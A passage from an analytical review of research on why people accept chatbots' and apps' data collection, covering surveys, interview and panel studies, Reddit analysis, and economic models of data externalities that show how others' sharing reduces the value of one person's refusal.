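They write that respondents "uniformly" rejected these exchanges, but the answers were too spread out for that. The standard deviation for email in exchange for the subscription was 32, and it could not have been more than about 25 if nobody had answered above 50. At least 8% of respondents must have leaned towards accepting that exchange, and the real share was probably higher.

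Respondents were fairly willing to share their chat history, which is harder to interpret. A resigned user might agree because the company already has it, while another might agree because she wants better answers and sees no harm in the chatbot remembering what she told it.

The same people judged 30 scenarios in which a user's ChatGPT conversations were shared. The scenarios varied who received them, why, and whether the user had agreed. On average, people found the sharing inappropriate, rating it 38 out of 100, with no detectable difference between hospitals, insurers and big technology companies as recipients. They rated sharing about 4 points lower when the user hadn't been told about the data collection, but about the same whether the user had been told or asked for consent. That could be because people see consent forms as a formality, which would fit resignation, though after 30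 similar scenarios they may have stopped noticing small differences in wording.

### Telling resignation from ignorance and trust

To find out why a user has not opted out, a researcher would need to know whether she wants to stop the company from using her chats, knows that she can, thinks the setting works, and trusts the company, as well as what she has actually done. None of the three academic surveys covers all of this.

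| What a survey would need to ask | Malki and colleagues | Gumusel and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want to stop it? | Partly: 9% quite or very concerned about training | Partly: 61% uncomfortable sharing personal data | Partly: average privacy concern 64 out of 100 |
| Does she know she can? | Yes: 29% knew | Not asked | Not asked |
| Does she think opting out works? | Yes: 10% thought it would do nothing | Not asked | Not asked |
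| Does she trust the company? | Only in written answers | Yes: average 2 out of 5 | Partly: average belief that chats stay private 40 out of 100 |
| What has she done? | Yes: 7% had opted out | Only what she intends to do | Only which topics she has discussed |

The British survey comes closest to testing whether resignation explains why people don't opt out. It suggests that people leave the setting alone mainly because they don't know about it or aren't concerned about training, rather than because they think it is useless. But only 15 people in the survey had opted out, too few to compare cynical users with the rest. The American surveys show widespread distrust among users, which is one part of resignation, but they cannot show that distrust is what stops people from acting.

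A better survey would ask the same people all five questions, and would ask whether they want to stop training on their data before mentioning the switch that lets them do so. A user who wants to stop it, knows about the switch, doubts that it works and leaves it on is resigned. A user who wants to stop it but has never heard of the switch might be uninformed, or might never have looked for one because she is resigned. To find out, the researcher could tell her where the switch is and check a week later whether she had turned it off.

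## Interviews and online comments: how people explain their acceptance

At least 46 people in the British survey of chatbot users knew they could opt out of training but had not done so, and nobody asked them why, as an interviewer could have. In one early study, Hargittai and Marwick ran focus groups in which students said that privacy violations were inevitable, then described the precautions they took anyway. But the researchers met each group only once, so they could not trace when or why the students had become resigned.

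Interviews are good for learning people's reasons, the words they use and the order in which things happened to them. They give little evidence of how common a reason is, partly because researchers often choose interviewees who differ from one another. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, the researchers chose 18 women from 201 eligible volunteers, aiming for equal numbers from states that ban abortion and states that allow it, and for a balance of high and low privacy concern. If half of the 18 were worried, that would only reflect how the researchers chose them.

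The reason people give may also be a justification they thought of afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. Someone who says she left a privacy setting alone because changing it is pointless could be similarly mistaken about her reason.

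### Leaving Google's settings alone

Alashwali and Cranor (2023), in *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia*, reported on interviews with 30 people in August 2021. Each participant opened their Google account and read out the settings, so the researchers did not have to rely on memory. At the time, Google saved web and app activity by default, but not location history. Of the 30 people, 28 had web and app activity on, and 20 had location history off.

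Eighteen people said they had never used these controls. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for not using the controls | People (of 18) | What some of them said |
|---|---|---|
| Too much effort | 8 | Four didn't know about the controls, and one was afraid of breaking their email |
| Convenience | 7 | They liked being able to find earlier searches |
| Nothing to hide | 4 | Their data wasn't important |
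| Little to gain | 3 | Two thought that Google or others might track them anyway |

Only two of the 18 gave a reason that expressed resignation. Satisfaction and lack of knowledge came up more often, and the latter fits the British finding that most people who hadn't opted out of training didn't know they could.

The default settings may explain more than any of these reasons. Most people had both settings at Google's defaults, which were on for web activity and off for location history. "Nothing to hide" could explain leaving web activity on, but not leaving location history off. People may have kept whatever they were given and found a reason when the interviewer asked, much like the shoppers with the stockings. But 18 of the 30 ranked location as highly private, so some probably wanted location history off. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study people whose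 defaults were reversed.

One participant said they had nothing to hide, but also that a company as big as Google would find a way to save whatever it wanted, legally or not. Both claims could be true, but they could also be excuses for doing nothing, as Hoffmann and colleagues' theory of cynicism would suggest.

Some people who seemed indifferent had just never seen what Google kept. Of the 29 participants who looked at their saved activity, 13 reacted negatively, 10 neutrally and 6 positively. Seven said they felt watched, and four said they would turn off saving or delete their data, though nobody checked whether they did. A few were neutral because they were resigned. One with a technical background called data collection an "inevitable devil" and said he hadn't bothered to turn it off because nobody can be sure that a company keeps its promises.

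These participants had no data protection law to rely on, because Saudi Arabia had not yet begun enforcing one. Most came from the country's western region, and many of the invitations went out through one university's mailing lists.

### Ten years with the same smartphone users

Interviewing the same people several times helps with the problem of made-up reasons, because researchers can compare what people say now with what they said years earlier. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014. They were aged 19 to 54 and included a farmer, a chef, a journalist and several students. The researchers asked the same questions again in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and 25 people completed all four interviews.

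Twenty of those 25 passed through the same three stages. They first accepted apps' requests for data as necessary, then became suspicious and tried to limit what apps collected, and finally decided that their efforts achieved little.

In 2014, a 27-year-old driver told interviewers it was reasonable for his phone to access his photos and audio, because otherwise he couldn't interact with it. By 2017 he had noticed that things he'd seen soon turned up in his recommended feed, and he wondered where the apps "stole this data from". In 2020 he was turning off important permissions. By 2023 he had tried asking an AI system fewer questions in the same window so that it would keep less information about him, but he decided this was "self deception" and said he now did basically nothing.

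A chef's views changed in much the same way. In 2014 he thought a map obviously needed his location. In 2020 he believed that blocking access to his voice alone made things a lot safer. By 2023 he had become a barber and was typing some questions to AI instead of speaking them, but he soon stopped because he thought one fewer voice message made no difference given everything AI already collected about him. In privacy calculus terms, he had come to believe that holding back would not lower his risk, so even a small inconvenience was a reason to stop.

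In the first stage, the purpose of each request seemed clear. People gave a social app access to their contacts so it could find their friends, and gave WeChat access to their photos so they could send them. A few already had doubts. An accountant didn't want to give a banking app his verification code but couldn't withdraw money without it.

People grew more suspicious when they saw signs of tracking. A designer looked at fishing equipment in one app and saw another app recommend fishing rods a minute later. Others noticed the light that shows when an app is using the microphone, or found in their phone's records that apps they weren't using at the time had accessed the microphone or photo library. A few were victims of crime, including a teacher who had left her phone number, ID number and bank card details on a website. Someone used her ID to take out a mortgage.

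People responded by doing more to protect themselves. In the 2017 and 2020 interviews, 16 people said they had cut back on what they posted or commented. Thirteen tried to confuse the apps' profiling, for example by deleting their search history or swiping quickly past recommended videos, and about two-thirds made more use of their phone's settings. But some were already reaching the limits of what they could do. A woman who controlled which videos she clicked on realized the app also seemed to measure how long she stayed on a page, and felt she couldn't control that too and still have a life.

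In the third stage, most people were more worried than before but did less to protect their privacy. Their earlier worries remained, and AI added new ones. The farmer now had to turn off location services, avoid tapping on recommendations by accident and watch what he said to his voice assistant. He found it exhausting and thought full protection was impossible.

### How resignation develops

Meng and colleagues use the term "cumulative infrastructure exposure" for the way each new kind of data collection changes what people think of the permissions they gave earlier. Sharing a contact list in 2014 seemed like a way to find friends, but after years of targeted recommendations it looked like helping to build a profile. They predict that people will become resigned if they discover what companies can do with data faster than they gain ways to control it, and will adapt if controls keep up.

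Showing people how apps use their data can make them feel worse. Microphone lights and access records made people more careful, but gave them no control over what companies inferred from data the companies already had. Cofone's proposal for clearer information would therefore need to come with a control people can use.

The order of events in this study is the best interview evidence that resignation reduces protection. The driver and the chef first protected themselves, then decided it was useless, then stopped. The 2020 transcripts record their earlier efforts, so they did not make up the futility to excuse never having tried. But people can also stop for another reason, such as tiredness, and then call protection useless. The interviews were three years apart, too far apart to show whether each person gave up on protection before or after deciding it was useless.

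Their experience resembles learned helplessness, although the driver admitted he had no clear evidence that his precautions had failed. He just saw no benefit from them. A data analyst, by contrast, kept reinstalling the video app Douyin and noticed that its recommendations changed a lot each time. He was one of three people who had reached the third stage but still took a few basic precautions in 2023. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that people keep taking precautions when they can see an effect.

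### People who did not follow the pattern

Five of the 25 people took a different path. One, a programmer, was resigned from the start. He said in 2014 that privacy problems were important but impossible to solve, and advised people to "just give up". His knowledge seems to have made him resigned sooner, as Hoffmann and colleagues suspected might happen to skilled users. In 2023, however, he said some precautions were worth taking.

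A woman who was a sex worker in 2014 and later became a cleaner said in every interview that privacy didn't matter much to her. She also said that she needed to be visible online for work and couldn't worry about privacy as well. A survey would probably count her as indifferent, but she seems to have given up privacy because she needed the work.

Three people were still actively protecting themselves in 2023: a doctoral student, the accountant and the teacher whose ID had been used for a mortgage. All three found it a heavy burden. The accountant kept turning permissions on and off and often felt "one step away from breaking down", but said he couldn't give up. The student still believed there were ways to avoid privacy breaches, and the teacher was afraid of another one. Exhaustion alone therefore doesn't always make people stop, contrary to a simple version of the fatigue theory.

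### Limits of the Chinese study

The study doesn't show that AI caused the final stage. Meng and colleagues defined that stage partly by people saying that newer technologies, such as AI, had made privacy risks more complicated, so the link between AI and resignation comes partly from the definition. Three people, an engineer, a journalist and a model, also reached the final stage earlier than most. The engineer was already saying in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, that "we can never win against technology".

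Other things also changed between 2020 and 2023. China's national privacy law took effect in 2021, and during the pandemic people had to show health codes on their phones to travel and enter buildings. Participants were also nine years older by the end. Without a comparison group, the researchers can't say how much each of these mattered.

Conditions in China may also make resignation more likely. A few "super apps" such as WeChat combine messaging, payments and other services, so leaving one is much harder than leaving a single-purpose app. Meng and colleagues think this strongly affected people's sense that they could not opt out and that AI had a complete picture of them. They also point to state surveillance and the blocking of many foreign services. They think the first two stages could happen anywhere, but they studied only China.

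The researchers found their first participants through their own social networks, community contacts and referrals, so the 80% who went through all three stages is not an estimate for Chinese smartphone users in general. Six people dropped out, and the attitudes of the four the researchers later reached had changed in much the same way.

Memory is less of a problem here than in most interview studies because the researchers relied mainly on what people said each year as evidence for that year. But people still had to recall what they had done since the last interview, and the researchers didn't check their phones. Being asked about privacy four times may also have made people think about it more.

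### Precautions among resigned chatbot users

The people in the Chinese study mostly stopped taking precautions once they became resigned. Some chatbot users are resigned to what the company does with their data but are still careful about what they type.

In February and March 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that act as a friend or partner. Participants generally felt in control of what they told the chatbot but not of what happened to that information afterward. One assumed that the company would keep a copy of any chat they deleted. Four used fake names, others avoided sharing photos or government identification numbers, and one used a separate email address.

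These precautions make sense for someone who distrusts the company. A deletion button works only if the company honors it, but a name that the user never typed can't leak. Resignation may therefore discourage people from using privacy settings more than from withholding information.

Several participants were more worried about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. They saw the chat history as the basis of the relationship, and one feared losing it because they enjoyed the conversations so much. Such users have a reason to keep their chats that has nothing to do with resignation, and they would lose a lot by using a switch like Gemini's, which turns off both training and saved history.

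Participants also judged a chatbot's discretion partly as they would a friend's. One felt that Replika was safer than a person because it couldn't gossip. That protects social privacy, but not privacy from the company that stores the conversation. Another was more careful with ChatGPT than with a companion chatbot because the companion felt more like a person.

Chiu and Foote use "resignation" loosely. Their example is a participant who said they didn't really care because their data was probably not that important. Under Draper and Turow's definition, that person is indifferent, not resigned, since nothing in the remark suggests that they wanted control. The sample also leaves out anyone who had quit a companion app over privacy, because every participant had used one within the past three months.

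### Talking to chatbots about mental health

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually concerned about it.

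Ten participants took steps to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out identifying details. A woman over 65 asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman and then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. The other 11 took no precautions. Seven of them saw possible harm but thought the immediate relief was worth it. Five thought protection was pointless, and one of these said he might as well "jump on the bandwagon". Five hoped their conversations would improve AI for other people.

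These numbers add up to more than 11, so some people gave more than one reason. At least one person must have both called protection pointless and said that the relief outweighed the risk. The interviewees therefore don't fall neatly into the traders and the resigned, and a survey that allowed only one reason would hide the overlap.

The benefit was large for many of these users. About half said professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. A transgender woman in a rural area had no friends and few therapists nearby. None of the 21 wanted to stop using the chatbot, although 17 had only a vague idea of what happened to their data.

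Others thought the law protected them, so they weren't resigned. Seven of the 21 wrongly believed that HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, covered their chatbot conversations. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed she had agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. Correcting this mistake might make people more careful, or resigned.

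Kwesi and colleagues also noticed that people who thought users were responsible for protecting their own data tended to take more precautions than those who left it to companies or the government. One resigned participant was an exception. She said that only you will care about you and urged people to be cautious, but she took no precautions herself and assumed that OpenAI probably sold whatever she shared. Like many respondents to the national surveys, she had given up on controlling her own data but still looked to the law, and she wanted much harsher penalties for companies that let breaches happen.

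### Intangible vulnerability

Some people guarded what they said about their mental health less carefully than their financial details or home address. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People know that this information is personal, but they struggle to imagine how anyone could use it against them. One man talked to a chatbot about his weight, which he didn't want to burden his wife with, yet he said that hacking would mainly worry him if it involved something like a credit card or his children's school.

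Whether people protected themselves also seemed to depend on the threat they imagined. Those who thought about hackers often left out identifying details, while those who feared that an employer or insurer would learn about their mental health seldom acted on that fear.

Intangible vulnerability is a different explanation from resignation. A resigned person thinks harm is possible but that she can't prevent it, while the man with the weight problem saw little harm to prevent. An example of how an insurer could use a conversation might make him more careful, but it would probably only confirm what a resigned person already believed.

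A simpler explanation for why people guard card numbers more is that they can easily leave a card number out of a conversation about anxiety, while leaving out the anxiety would defeat the purpose. They may understand both risks and take the easy precaution. It is also not clear that they rank the risks wrongly, since card fraud is common and Kwesi and colleagues give no evidence on how often anyone misuses chatbot conversations about mental health. But Kwesi and colleagues are probably right that removing names may not be enough, because the remaining details can still identify someone.

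### Popularity as a sign of safety

Some people accept a chatbot's data practices because its popularity makes them trust it, which is a weak reason for trust. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 American users of generative AI. Fourteen said popularity had influenced their choice of tool, and ten of these took it as a sign of better privacy and security protection. One participant felt fairly safe with ChatGPT because any problem they had would also affect everyone else.

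This is closer to trust than to resignation, though the two could easily look the same in usage records. It also has limits, since uncertainty about privacy and security made participants less willing to use AI for high-stakes purposes and was part of why some gave up a tool. Cao and colleagues found that people rarely chose a tool based on companies' privacy information, which they often considered incomplete or not credible.

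### What ChatGPT users write on Reddit

People in interviews may try to please the interviewer. Forum posts avoid this problem because their writers don't know that a researcher will read them. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh collected about 2.5 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and July 2024. This is the analysis Tran and colleagues cited on how users react to security incidents.

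They trained software to find posts about security and privacy, and it picked out 30,240, or 1.2% of the total, by 18,851 users. They then read and coded 440 of these by hand and described four attitudes:

- Cautious users protect themselves, for example by removing personal details with a script before pasting in text or by running an AI model on their own computer.
- Inquisitive users ask how companies handle their data. Some asked ChatGPT itself whether it really deleted their chats, and believed the answer.
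- Dismissive users put the benefits first and often mock other people's worries or complain about privacy laws.
- Resigned users think that resisting is useless. One wrote, "At some point, I gave up."

Ali and colleagues counted how often posts raised each concern, but not how many users held each attitude, so the study can't show how common resignation is. Posts about what data companies collect were the most common, at 43.7%. Even a count of resigned users would be hard to interpret, because people who think nothing can be done have little reason to join a discussion about privacy settings.

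The researchers also checked whether the number of posts changed around 38 events. Posts about platform security rose after a bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. One alarmed user planned to delete their account once they had a refund. The rise shows that people were paying attention, but not whether they were becoming more careful, more resigned or both.

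Some of the mistrust on the forum was outdated or mistaken. Users suspected that they had lost features by opting out of training, or that OpenAI had deliberately made the site worse for people who refused. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and off. The suspicion had some basis, though, because OpenAI had once made ChatGPT users give up their chat history to opt out. Old practices can apparently keep people wary after a company changes them.

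Strong legal rights didn't reassure everyone either. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased, but several users doubted that a company could do this once it had trained a model on their chats. Other users, including some Europeans, complained that the law delayed new features, and one European wanted to waive the protection to get a feature sooner. Ali and colleagues don't say where their resigned users live, so we can't tell from the study whether resignation is less common where the law is stronger.

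The difference between dismissive and resigned users can be small. A dismissive user argued that every device and website was already watching people, so there was no reason to care. A resigned user wrote that companies harvest the data of anyone with a phone, "so who cares". Ali and colleagues put them in different groups, although both reasoned from the belief that companies already have everyone's data. Researchers can't tell from a single post whether the user ever wanted control, and the 440 posts came from 433 different people, so they could hardly follow anyone's thinking over time.

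## The reasoning that everyone is exposed anyway

Both dismissive and resigned users on Reddit argued that companies already have everyone's data. This collective-vulnerability reasoning can combine up to four claims, each of which needs a separate answer: my data is already out there, I'm too ordinary to interest anyone, a leak would affect everyone, and one more disclosure changes nothing.

The privacy calculus shows how these arguments differ. Under this model, a person should disclose something if the benefit exceeds (p₁ − p₀) × H, where H is the severity of a harm and p₁ and p₀ are its chances with and without disclosure. If her data is already out there, p₀ is high, so withholding it protects her little. If she is too ordinary to interest anyone, both chances are low. If one more disclosure changes nothing, the two chances are almost equal. If a leak would hit everyone else too, p₁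 or H is sometimes lower, but many harms are just as likely and severe.

Few researchers have studied this reasoning directly, and there seems to be no survey of how common it is. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2024) name it in *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning*, where they call one theme "feeling secure through shared vulnerability". They interviewed 20 students at an American business school who had just studied one topic with ChatGPT and another with Google. They reported a theme even if only one student raised it, so the study can't show how many students felt this way.

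Psychologists have studied optimism bias much more than the reasoning that everyone is exposed anyway. In 1980 Neil Weinstein found that students, on average, thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes. Someone who takes comfort in shared vulnerability thinks she is as likely to suffer as others are, so a questionnaire on optimism bias would not identify her.

### "Every company has my data already"

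One of the business students thought that "every company has my data already". *Privacy in the Public Eye* (Heumann, Serrentino-Mullins and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar view from focus groups on privacy held with New Jersey adults in 2019. Asked about laws on secretly recording conversations, one person replied that "everything is being recorded anyway".

Data breaches give some support to the claim that everyone is exposed anyway. *Pwned* (Cor and Sood, 2019) used a representative sample of 5,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov drew from its panel in July 2018. YouGov looked up the email address it held for each person on Have I Been Pwned, a site that catalogs known breaches. At least 83% of the addresses had been in a breach, and the average was three breaches per address. People with postgraduate degrees had more breaches on average than people who had not finished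 high school (3.2 against 2.35), probably because they used more online services.

The true figures must be higher, because many people have several email addresses, companies don't discover or report every breach, and the site withholds sensitive ones, such as the breach of the infidelity site Ashley Madison. But about a third of the records came from spam lists, which marketers often compile from several sources, so an address on one doesn't mean that anyone broke into the person's account. Without spam lists and unverified breaches, the average falls to about two per person.

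Most Americans are therefore in some leaked file, but that file may hold only an email address and an old password, which can be changed. It would not reveal that a user's left hand went numb last night. She would create that record by typing it into a chatbot, and a later leak could expose only what she had typed. She is almost certain to get spam whether or not she types it, but the chance that an insurer learns about her hand may be close to zero until she tells someone.

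The claim is strongest for facts that never change. Once criminals have someone's date of birth and national ID number, hiding them from one more company does little to prevent fraud. The claim is much weaker for recent information, which older breaches can't contain. In *Why privacy matters when "they already have your data"*, the Stanford student Angela Nguyen gives the example of SafeGraph, a data broker that in 2022 was selling information on visits to abortion clinics, including how long people stayed and where they went next.

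### "I am just an ordinary person"

A farmer in the ten-year Chinese study by Meng and colleagues said in 2014, "I am just an ordinary person, what privacy is there to speak of". By 2020 he had turned off some permissions because his phone had information about him that he wanted to keep to himself. By 2023 he thought his data would always leak through one channel or another. Only this later view counts as resignation, because in 2014 he thought he had nothing to protect.

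A Reddit user quoted by Ali and colleagues asked, "Who cares if some random person overseas knows some of my personal data?" In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), a participant thought someone with access to the messages could identify the writer, but was "not sure if this information could be of any use to harm me". Only six of about 40 participants named a concrete consequence of a privacy breach, such as blackmail or tracking. This is close to what Kwesi and colleagues call intangible vulnerability.

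Being one of millions of users does protect people from human readers, because staff can read only a small share of chats. If they picked 10,000 chats at random from a billion, the chance that they would read any particular one would be 1 in 100,000.

Software can go through everyone's data without any employee taking an interest in a particular person. In 2016 Google released a travel app that showed users trips they had never entered, because it had found the bookings in their Gmail. Companies that set prices or choose ads also make most of their money from ordinary people, so being ordinary doesn't protect anyone from them. One Reddit user worried that insurers or lenders could buy what people tell ChatGPT, and asked who would give a suicidal person an insurance policy.

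A few details combined can also single out one person in a large group. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) repeats a well-known estimate that date of birth, gender and zip code together identify at least 87% of Americans. A zip code with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 women, and there are about 29,000 possible dates of birth over 80 years. If birthdays were spread evenly, a woman there would have only about a one-in-six chance of sharing all three details with anyone. Many zip codes are larger, and the computer scientist Philippe Golle later put the national figure at 63%, which is still most of the population.

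Similar words can express different attitudes. A young adult in Heumann and colleagues' groups said "I'm just one person" about Google's search history, right after calling the individual powerless. That is resignation, while the farmer in 2014 was closer to indifference. A survey that asked people whether they agreed with "I'm just one person" would not distinguish the two attitudes.

In the same groups, people who welcomed new technology often challenged the others to name a privacy problem that had seriously hurt someone, and often nobody could. They had a point, since any one disclosure probably carries little risk of serious harm. Someone who discloses for that reason is trading privacy for a benefit, as the privacy calculus describes, and isn't resigned.

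### "If my data is at risk, everybody's data is at risk"

The student behind the theme of shared vulnerability reasoned that "if my data is at risk, everybody's data is at risk". This argument has two sensible versions. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a lot to lose from a leak, so it may guard their data better than a small company would, which is a reason to trust it and lowers p₁. A leak of everyone's chats might also embarrass each person less, because acquaintances would have many other people's chats to read. That lowers H, but only for harms to social privacy.

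Other harms don't shrink when more people share the exposure. One person in the Chinese study said that a scammer had used leaked information to cheat their child out of a large sum. The family's loss would be no smaller even if millions of other people were in the same leak and lost nothing. If a leak revealed everyone's questions about abortion, women in states that ban it would have far more to fear than women elsewhere.

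Exposure can help some people while it hurts others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) describes an insurer whose customers value a policy at either $3 or $1. The insurer charges $3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the customer would pay that much, and $1 otherwise. When a shop gives the insurer a record about one of the shop's customers, the insurer revises its estimates for similar people, including some who have never bought anything from the shop. With invented numbers, one such woman whose estimated chance rises from 30% to 36% would lose the $1 price, while one such man whose chance falls from 36% to 30% would gain it.

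### "One less voice message really makes no difference"

The chef in the Chinese study, who had been typing some questions to AI instead of speaking them, concluded that everyone is exposed anyway. A simple calculation supports him for information of the same kind, because each additional message adds less to what a company can infer. Suppose a company wants to estimate a trait that varies between people with a variance of 1, such as how anxious someone is about their health. With no data on a person, its best guess is the average, with an average squared error of 1. Each message gives it a reading of the trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The first message cuts the error to 1/2, the second to 1/3, and the tenth to 1/11. The eleventh cuts it only to 1/12, removing less than 1% of the original error.

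But the same reasoning applies to every message after the first few, and together those messages remove almost all of the company's uncertainty about the person sending them. Someone who decides on each message separately will never find one worth withholding, even if she would gladly have withheld them all. She would do better to choose a rule, such as never discussing her health with a chatbot.

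A message about a new topic is also like a first message, even if the company already knows a lot about the user. A later detail can matter more than earlier ones if it identifies someone when combined with them. In the example above, a woman's gender and zip code narrow the candidates to about 5,000, and adding her date of birth usually leaves one.

### What other people's data reveals

A more serious reason to doubt the value of refusing is that other people's data can reveal facts about someone who shares nothing. Economists call this a data externality. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) cites a study in which two MIT students predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their Facebook friends. A man who kept his own private could still be predictable because his friends had disclosed theirs. Similarly, the woman with the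 numb hand may have left out that her mother had multiple sclerosis, but if her brother mentions it to the same chatbot, a company that linked their accounts could learn it.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) work out how much a person's own refusal to share data still protects them. Suppose the woman and her brother each have a trait with variance 1, and the two traits have correlation r. As before, sharing gives the company a reading of the sharer's trait with noise of variance 1, and the fall in the company's average squared error measures what it has learned.

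1. If only her brother shares, the company's error about her falls by r²/2.
2. This leaves an error of V = 1 − r²/2.
3. If she then shares too, the error falls by a further V²/(V + 1), which equals (2 − r²)²/(2(4 − r²)).

When r = 0.5, her brother's data removes 0.125 and leaves 0.875. Her own data then removes 0.875²/1.875, or about 0.41. Rows in the table may not add up exactly because of rounding.

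| Correlation between their traits | What the company learns about her if only he shares | What her own sharing adds | What it learns if both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

Collective-vulnerability reasoning is therefore partly right. When the correlation is 0.9, her refusal withholds only about a third of what the company could learn. But few pairs of people are that alike. Siblings' heights, for example, have a correlation of about 0.5, and at that level her refusal still withholds about three-quarters.

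The formula of Acemoglu and colleagues also covers a company that combines data from millions of users. If 100 other people share their data and any two people's traits have a correlation of 0.5, the others' data alone removes 0.49 of the error in the company's estimate of a user, and her own data removes a further 0.17. If the correlation is 0.1, data from even 1,000 others removes less than 0.10, and her own removes a further 0.43.

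Refusing to share data is therefore least useful for hiding traits that run in families or groups of friends, and most useful for hiding particular events in one person's life. A company would not learn from other people's data that a user's hand went numb on Tuesday evening.

### How expecting others to share becomes self-fulfilling

Suppose the woman and her brother would each lose $100 if the company learned their traits exactly, and proportionally less if it learned part. Their traits have a correlation of 0.9, and the company offers each of them $30 for their data. If she expects her brother to refuse, sharing would cost her $50 of privacy, so she refuses too. If she expects him to accept, sharing would cost her only another $22, so she accepts. Her brother faces the same choice.

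If both users accept, each gets $30 but loses $63 of privacy, ending up $33 worse off than if both had refused. If each expected the other to accept, the company could get both to accept for just over $22 each. It could therefore pay less if users believed that everyone else was already sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company always gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible, so their model doesn't explain where such a belief comes from.

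The model gives a rational explanation for resigned behavior that doesn't depend on fatigue, cynicism or misleading privacy settings. It also supports Solove's objection to inferring how much people value privacy from what they accept for their data. When the correlation between two people's data is 0.9, the company can profitably buy both sets even if the two people value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the company. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

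All this is theory, and the sizes of the effects depend on correlations that the paper doesn't measure. There is also little sign that users reason this way. The chef, for example, gave up because of what he thought AI already knew about him, and didn't mention other people's data. A researcher could test the theory by telling half of a group of chatbot users that most people leave training switched on, then checking whether that half opts out less often than the rest.

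### The case for joint protection

Refusing together is more useful when other people's sharing makes one person's refusal less useful. With a correlation of 0.9, the woman withholds 0.22 by refusing alone, but if her brother also refuses, the company learns none of the 0.63 it could have learned about her. Someone who believes that everyone is exposed therefore has good reason to want common rules, as many resigned Americans do.

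An informal agreement might not hold, because the company could pay her brother a little over $50, enough to win him over whatever she did. She would then accept a little over $22. Some Rutgers focus group participants who thought individuals could protect themselves saw a related problem. They doubted that enough other people had the interest or skill to use tools such as encryption, and thought that without wider use, privacy would survive only among small groups of enthusiasts.

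Education would not be enough either. Choi, Jeon and Kim show that a monopoly platform can collect too much data even when every customer understands exactly what she is consenting to, because she ignores how her consent affects other people. Requiring companies to ask permission doesn't solve this if they can offer a discount to those who agree. Gemini's design works a little like such a discount, because users who refuse training lose their saved chats. Choi, Jeon and Kim find that it would help to require companies to treat users the same whether or not they consent, and that lawmakers may also need to ban the collection of some kinds of data. They add that people may share too little when their data helps others more than it harms them, as might happen in medical research, so a general ban would also prevent some useful sharing.

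Two other proposals would allow more sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could alter each person's data before a company receives it, removing whatever it reveals about other people. The intermediary would need to know how people's data is related, and everyone would have to trust it. Sun proposes letting each customer decide whether a company may use someone else's record to set her price. In Sun's model, this works better than either a ban or no rule, because customers would block the uses that hurt them and allow those that help. In practice, people would have to make decisions about strangers' records, when many already find their own too much to manage.

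People can also help one another without waiting for a law. *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (Shiri, Xiong and Guo, 2025) examines discussions on the question-and-answer site Quora, where users swap advice on privacy risks, protective steps and their legal rights. It argues that privacy efforts have concentrated on regulation and product design and neglected such collective approaches, and it calls for tools that make this knowledge easier to share. Such advice could help someone who has never heard of the training switch. It would do less about data externalities, which shrink only if enough other people hold back their data too.

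## Studies that measure resignation and protective behaviour in the same people

Believing that everyone is exposed anyway adds to people's risk only if it leads them to do less to protect themselves. Researchers have tested this by asking the same people about their attitudes and their precautions. In most of these surveys, people who have given up on protection report taking somewhat fewer precautions. But in a German survey that separated giving up from feeling powerless, powerlessness alone made no detectable difference to the precautions people reported. The surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether people gave up before or after they began taking fewer precautions.

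### Do worried people protect themselves more?

Resignation can weaken the effect of worry only if worry has an effect. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017), in *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures. They were no less likely to use social networks, the only result that fitted the privacy paradox. The findings held across genders, cultures and legal systems.

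The links are weak, however. Across the 37 studies of disclosure, the correlation with concern was −0.13. If people were divided into a more worried half and a less worried half, about 46% of the more worried would share more than the typical person, compared with 54% of the less worried. So it is not unusual for a woman who worries about her data to tell a chatbot about her numb hand, even though worry holds people back a little.

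In another meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues (2020) concluded that the privacy paradox exists, but Dienlin and Sun (2021) dispute this in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* Results like these are sensitive to the statistical model. If worry reduces sharing only by making people intend to share less, a model that compares people with the same intentions would show no effect of worry.

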